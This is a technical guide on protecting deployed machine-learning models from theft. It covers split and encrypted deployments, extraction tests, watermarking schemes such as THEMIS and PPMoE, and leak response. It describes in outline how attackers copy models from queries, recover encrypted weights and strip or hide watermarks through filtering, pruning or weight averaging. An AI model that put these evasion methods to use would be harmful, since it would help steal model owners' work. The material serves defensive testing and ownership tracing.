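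The problem remains with newer tools. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that TensorShield, which protects only selected weights, needs between 23 minutes and 1 hour 25 minutes to profile the hardware. If 50 phone models each needed a separate profile, that would take 19 to 71 hours. The machine time is manageable, but someone has to obtain the phones and check the results. Huang, Zheng and colleagues also note that phones still lack a widely used system for running protected models across different formats, frameworks and chips. Until one exists, a cost estimate for a TEE on phones should include building part of that system.

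### Servers that have to stay up

Splitting or encrypting a model reduces the owner's computing bill, but the owner must still keep a server running. The split version of product A can't answer requests if the server with the last layer stops. A server with 99.9% availability is down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If traffic is spread evenly, that would affect 300,000 of product A's 300 million requests, as many as if the whole model were in the cloud.

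The small machines cost about $1,200 a year, but somebody has to apply security updates and respond when a machine fails at night. If this takes 5% of one engineer's time, it costs $7,250 a year, about six times as much as the machines. The 5% is another judgement, and a company that already has staff on call would pay less.

An encrypted model depends on its key server less often, and the owner can choose how often. If a million devices each needed a new key every 24 hours, a one-hour server failure would leave about 42,000 of them without a valid key. With keys that last 30 days, it would affect about 1,400, and almost none if each device tried to renew its key a week early. However, the longer-lasting keys could let a customer keep using the model for up to 30 days after the owner cancels their licence.

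Product B's bank can manage this duty fairly easily because Apple issues the keys for encrypted Core ML models, and customers already need the bank's own servers to see their accounts. A small company that sells an offline app may have no other reason to run a server, but it would have to maintain one for as long as customers expect to install the app on new phones, perhaps years after the last sale.

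## Testing the protection and tracing copies

The team that built a protected deployment will usually believe it works, so the person who signs off the release needs independent evidence. Each test should follow from the owner's statement of what is being protected, who might attack it and how much loss is acceptable. The owner should write down the pass condition before testing starts, because a bad result is easy to excuse afterwards.

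### What to ask for before release

| Deployment | What the tester starts with | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted | an ordinary account and a set number of queries | the tester's copy is no better than one trained from a public model on bought labels | a better copy, or weights worked out from the responses |
| Cloud-hosted | an ordinary employee's login | no access to the weights, and the attempt raises an alert | a copied file, or no alert |
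| Split model | the same queries and the shipped part | the copy is within a set margin of the query-only baseline | a clearly better copy, or a public layer that works in place of the withheld one |
| Encrypted on-device | the app package | no usable weights and no key | a file that an ordinary machine learning library can load |
| Encrypted on-device, with or without a TEE | a device the tester controls, a working account and a set budget | no complete model that runs outside the app | such a model, or a key server that accepts a fake device |

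Suppose product A runs in the cloud and limits each visitor to 100 photographs a day, so one visitor can collect 10,000 answers in 100 days. The tester trains one copy of a public network on those answers and a second copy on 10,000 photographs labelled by people, which cost $400 at 4 cents each. If the first copy is no better than the second, a thief would save at most about $400 by using the product's answers.

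A test of an encrypted model shows whether a particular tester can recover it within a given budget. If the owner pays for 20 days at $1,500 a day and the tester recovers the model on day 8, the theft costs about $12,000 in labour. If the tester fails, the owner knows only that this person couldn't do it for $30,000. Product C's owner should count the protection as broken even if the tester recovers only the fine-tuning changes, because those are the asset.

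Product B needs a different test, because its statement allows a fraudster to learn the weights. The bank should give the tester the weights and check whether the tester can then get into a test account.

### A worked test of a split model

In a test by Zhang and colleagues, the original model was a ResNet18 network that sorts the small images in CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. The attacker started from public weights and could make fewer than 500 queries. In the split version, the TEE protected only the last layer.

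The last column of the table measures how well attacks prepared on the copy work on the original. The attacker uses the copy to make small changes to images, then tries the changed images on the original.

| | Accuracy | Fidelity | Altered images that fool the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.94% | 100% | – |
| Copy from queries alone | 15.41% | 15.49% | 25.98% |
| Copy with all but the last layer exposed | 70.11% | 75.72% | 99.68% |

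With queries alone, the attacker got a nearly useless copy. Using the exposed layers as well raised its accuracy by 54.7 percentage points, closing about 85% of the gap with the original. If the owner had set a margin of five points, this gain would have far exceeded it and the split would have failed.

The number of test images limits how small a difference the owner can detect. With CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images, a score near 70% is accurate to within about 0.9 points. With 100 images, the uncertainty is about nine points in either direction, which is too large to test for a five-point margin.

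The owner also needs an absolute limit on the query-only copy's score. If that copy had scored 75% and the other 77%, the split would have passed, even though anyone with an account could have made a good copy.

For product B, the last column matters most. The second copy disagreed with the original on about a quarter of the test images, yet nearly all the altered images made with it fooled the original. A bank that looked only at accuracy or fidelity would underestimate how useful such a copy is to a fraudster.

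### Tests that pass too easily

An attack may fail only because the tester ran out of time or used an old tool. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two tools on 21 encrypted models from Android apps. The older tool, by Sun and colleagues, recovered 7, while the paper's own tool recovered 19. In a pilot study, the older method had often produced files without the descriptions of inputs and outputs needed to use a model. The new tool filled in some of this missing information by recording the functions that the app called. If a tester reports recovering "only an incomplete file", the owner should pay for more days of testing before deciding that the protection has passed.

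The owner should also remove obstacles that wouldn't stop a real attacker. Nayan and colleagues, for example, were held up because they lacked bank accounts and phone numbers, so the bank should give Product B's tester both.

Ranking copies by accuracy alone can be misleading, because a less accurate copy may have higher fidelity, meaning that it gives the same answer as the original more often. In the ResNet18 tests, the copy of a model protected by SOTER was right on 79.28% of images and matched the original's answer on 86.92%. The copy of a model protected by ShadowNet was right on slightly fewer images, 78.51%, but matched the original's answer on 92.42%. Which copy is more dangerous depends on what the attacker wants it for.

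Almost any split model can look safe if the tests leave out attackers who use public models. According to Zhang and colleagues, the papers behind DarkneTZ and Magnitude reported good protection against attackers who had neither a pre-trained model nor public data. Both schemes did badly once the attacker had a public model to start from.

The choice of starting model also affects the result. Against TEESlice on the same task, the attacker's copy reached 10.90% accuracy when it used the protected model's full architecture, but 18.33% when it used only the architecture of the underlying public network. The query-only copy scored 15.41%, so a tester who tried only the full architecture would have reported that the exposed part didn't help the attacker. The test report should list every starting model tried and give the result for the most accurate copy.

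### Marking a finished model

A model can still leak after passing every test, so the owner should be able to recognise it in someone else's product. A watermark is a secret pattern in a model's weights or behaviour that identifies copies. The owner has to add it before release.

Developers usually add a watermark by training the model on specially marked examples. TensorFlow Lite, the common file format for phone models, supports inference but not this kind of training. THEMIS instead takes the model out of the app and rebuilds it as an editable file, using the published description of the format. It then calculates new weights for one layer near the output and puts the watermarked model back into the app.

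Suppose a marked input gives the toy network logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for bird. THEMIS swaps the first two to get 2, 3 and 0, then solves for last-layer weights that turn the hidden state into these numbers. It solves for many marked inputs at once and uses the weights that fit best. In an image classifier, the mark might be a small square in one corner, so that the model labels a cat photograph with the square as "dog".

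Huang and colleagues tested this on three image networks and four datasets. When they had no training data, they made substitutes from public computer-generated images.

| | Marked inputs that gave the planned answer | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With plenty of training data | 92.6 to 98.8% | at most 0.87 points |
| With no training data | 80.1 to 89.6% | 3.5 to 12.76 points |

The largest loss was for a traffic-sign classifier, whose accuracy fell from 88.06% to 75.30%. That drop would be unacceptable in most products, but the second row covers models marked by an app store that has never seen the developers' data. A model's owner has the data, so they should expect results closer to the first row.

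The researchers also tried the tool on 403 real Android apps and marked the models in 327, or 81%. The other apps resisted repackaging or used unfamiliar decryption code. Neither problem affects an owner who marks the model before encrypting and packaging it. The whole process took less than five minutes for each of the five apps described in detail.

The mark is a deliberate error, so its placement needs care. In one of these apps, the model could classify a marked stop sign as "go straight". Product B's bank must never use a mark that makes the model accept a face it would otherwise reject, because anyone who discovered the mark could open other people's accounts.

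### Planted responses as evidence

An owner who is still training the model can plant odd answers directly. Warden suggests training an image model to answer "Duck" whenever it sees the Starbucks logo. The owner's app can ignore this answer, but a copy in another product would probably still give it, even if the thief had slightly changed the weights. Warden also suggests putting a copyright notice in the model file. This takes less work, but a thief can delete it without affecting the model.

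Several unrelated planted answers are much better evidence of copying than one. Suppose the owner plants ten, and a model that isn't a copy has a 1% chance of giving each of them. The chance that it gives at least four is about two in a million, assuming the ten are independent. Ten photographs with the same secret square are much weaker evidence, because they test one planted behavior ten times.

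For marks like these, the owner needs a threshold based on unmarked models. Huang and colleagues compared 100 marked and 100 clean models, and counted a suspect as a copy if at least 40% of marked inputs gave the planned answer. *DeepTracer* (2025), which designs its marks to carry over into stolen models, uses 20%. Neither threshold applies to other methods. Even if a threshold produces no false alarms on 100 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, so an owner planning to accuse someone should test more clean models.

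A dishonest person can also claim a model that they never marked. *MeMark* (2026), which describes a watermark for networks whose units communicate in pulses, considers an attacker who produces a convincing response from someone else's published model. The owner can prevent this dispute by recording the evidence before release, for example by leaving a sealed list of the planted inputs and answers with a notary. The two-in-a-million figure is also valid only if the owner chose the ten oddities beforehand, because anyone who searches a finished model for strange answers will find some.

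### A different mark for each customer

If every copy of a model carries the same watermark, the watermark can identify the model's owner but not the person who leaked it. Meta released its LLaMA language model only to approved researchers, but within days it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where it was recognizable as Meta's without a watermark. The French company Mistral blamed a leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early access customers".

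*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) proposes a separate watermark for each customer. The method, PPMoE, works on language models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A secret trigger in the prompt makes the model send one token to chosen experts. Each of 16 triggers has four possible choices, so the owner can encode 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, different customer numbers.

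The owner trains 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each choice at each trigger. This one-time training took 1.3 hours for one model and 2.1 hours for another on a single graphics processor. Each customer's copy combines 16 of the sets, and making a new copy took 0.6 or 3.2 seconds.

With full access to the leaked files, the researchers identified the right customer among 10,000 every time. With access only to a model's text output, they recovered the complete number in 234 of 240 tests, using 128 queries per copy. The marked models kept 96.9% of their original accuracy on average, but some losses were larger. For example, one model's score on a reading test fell from 45.7% to 38.3%.

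Product C may not have experts of this kind, but its owner probably has few enough customers to train a separate mark into each hospital's copy. The mark would show which hospital a stolen copy came from, but not whether the administrator or an intruder took it. The vendor of product B's face check could use a different mark for each bank. Marking each phone's copy would be much less practical, because the app store delivers the same file to many phones.

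### How a mark gets lost

A thief can convert a stolen model to another format, change its weights, or add a program that screens its inputs and answers. Huang, Zheng and colleagues list conversion, re-encryption and screening as unsolved problems for watermarks in phone apps. Conversion removes notices stored in the file and can disturb the confidence scores that some watermarks depend on. Screening can prevent the owner from triggering a watermark that is still in the weights. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that filtering unusual queries can hide planted responses in language models with little or no loss of usefulness. PPMoE's triggers are rare punctuation or invented words, which such a filter might well catch.

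Direct access to the suspect's file makes the evidence much stronger. In one PPMoE test, the attacker deleted the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers. Liu and colleagues could then read only 69 to 77% of the digits from the model's choice of experts, but they could still read all the digits from the weights. An owner may need a court order to get the file.

Customers can also combine their copies by averaging the weights. If one copy has a 1 at some position and another has a 3, the average contains half of each mark, so the owner can still tell that both values contributed. As the number of customers grows, more groups could have produced the same mixture. With the standard 16-digit numbers, the researchers reliably identified everyone in groups of up to 20 when there were 100 customers, but only in groups of up to 5 when there were 10,000. With 8-digit numbers and 10,000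 customers, they could not reliably identify even one member of a pair.

THEMIS has had less testing against removal. Huang and colleagues did not try fine-tuning or deleting parts of the model because they considered phone models read-only. But their own tool makes these models editable, so a capable thief could presumably do the same.

*MeMark* makes no claims about copies trained only on the model's answers, because they may learn the task without inheriting the mark. The planted behaviour from THEMIS did carry over in tests with three copying methods, and the copies gave the planned answer to 82.6 to 93.7% of marked inputs. A mark in the model's behaviour is therefore more likely to survive this kind of copying than one that exists only in the weights.

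*ModelShield* (Pang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) traces copies of cloud-hosted language models by adding a hidden instruction to work special words into the model's answers. A copy trained on those answers tends to favour the same words. The owner scores the suspect model's text for these words, runs a statistical test on the top-scoring 1%, and flags the model as a copy if the result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This threshold is too lenient for checking many models, because testing 100 innocent ones could produce about five false accusations. A thief can also try to hide the copying by editing the answers or mixing in other training text, although the detector is designed to cope with some of this.

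### Responding to a leak

| Deployment | What to do at once | What to change in the next version | What the thief keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted | save the logs, close the accounts, and replace stolen passwords and access keys | return less detail and plant new responses | collected answers, or the whole model if the file leaked |
| Split model | save the logs and close the accounts | retrain and replace both parts | the old shipped part and any replacement for the withheld one |
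| Encrypted on-device | stop issuing keys for the leaked version and find out how it leaked | fix the weakness and ship new weights under a new key | the old model |

Changing the encryption key does not protect copies that already exist. A thief who has saved the decrypted weights no longer needs a key, and the old key still opens any old encrypted files that people have kept. The new key protects only what the owner encrypts with it afterwards. Encrypting the same weights again does not keep them secret from a thief who already has them.

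The owner should also know how quickly it can cut off a customer. Product C contacts the key server only when it starts, so a hospital that loses its licence could keep running the model until the next restart. Before release, the owner should cancel a test licence and time how long the model continues to work.

Replacing only the withheld part of a split model doesn't help much, because a thief who has recovered product A's old last layer can still attach it to the layers on the web page. The owner has to change those layers too, and even then the thief will still have the complete old classifier. This matters less the faster the old version loses its value.

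Product B's bank should tighten its other login checks immediately, since retraining the model may take weeks. Retraining may not stop a fraudster who has already prepared altered photographs. In the ResNet18 test, images made with an imperfect copy almost always fooled the original, so images made with the old face check may also fool a slightly different new one. The bank should test the new version on such images before releasing it.

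The owner should collect evidence before sending a legal notice, because a warned suspect can take the product down or start filtering queries. The owner can test the product through an ordinary customer account, with an independent witness present. Each check reveals a planted input to the suspect, so the owner should keep some unused for a court's expert.

The legal claim depends on what the thief took. If the thief copied the model file, the owner should ask a lawyer how copyright law treats model weights in the countries involved. If someone trained a copy on a cloud service's answers, the owner may have to rely on terms of use that forbid such training. Product C's contract should already require the hospital to report a leak, preserve its records and let an expert examine the server.
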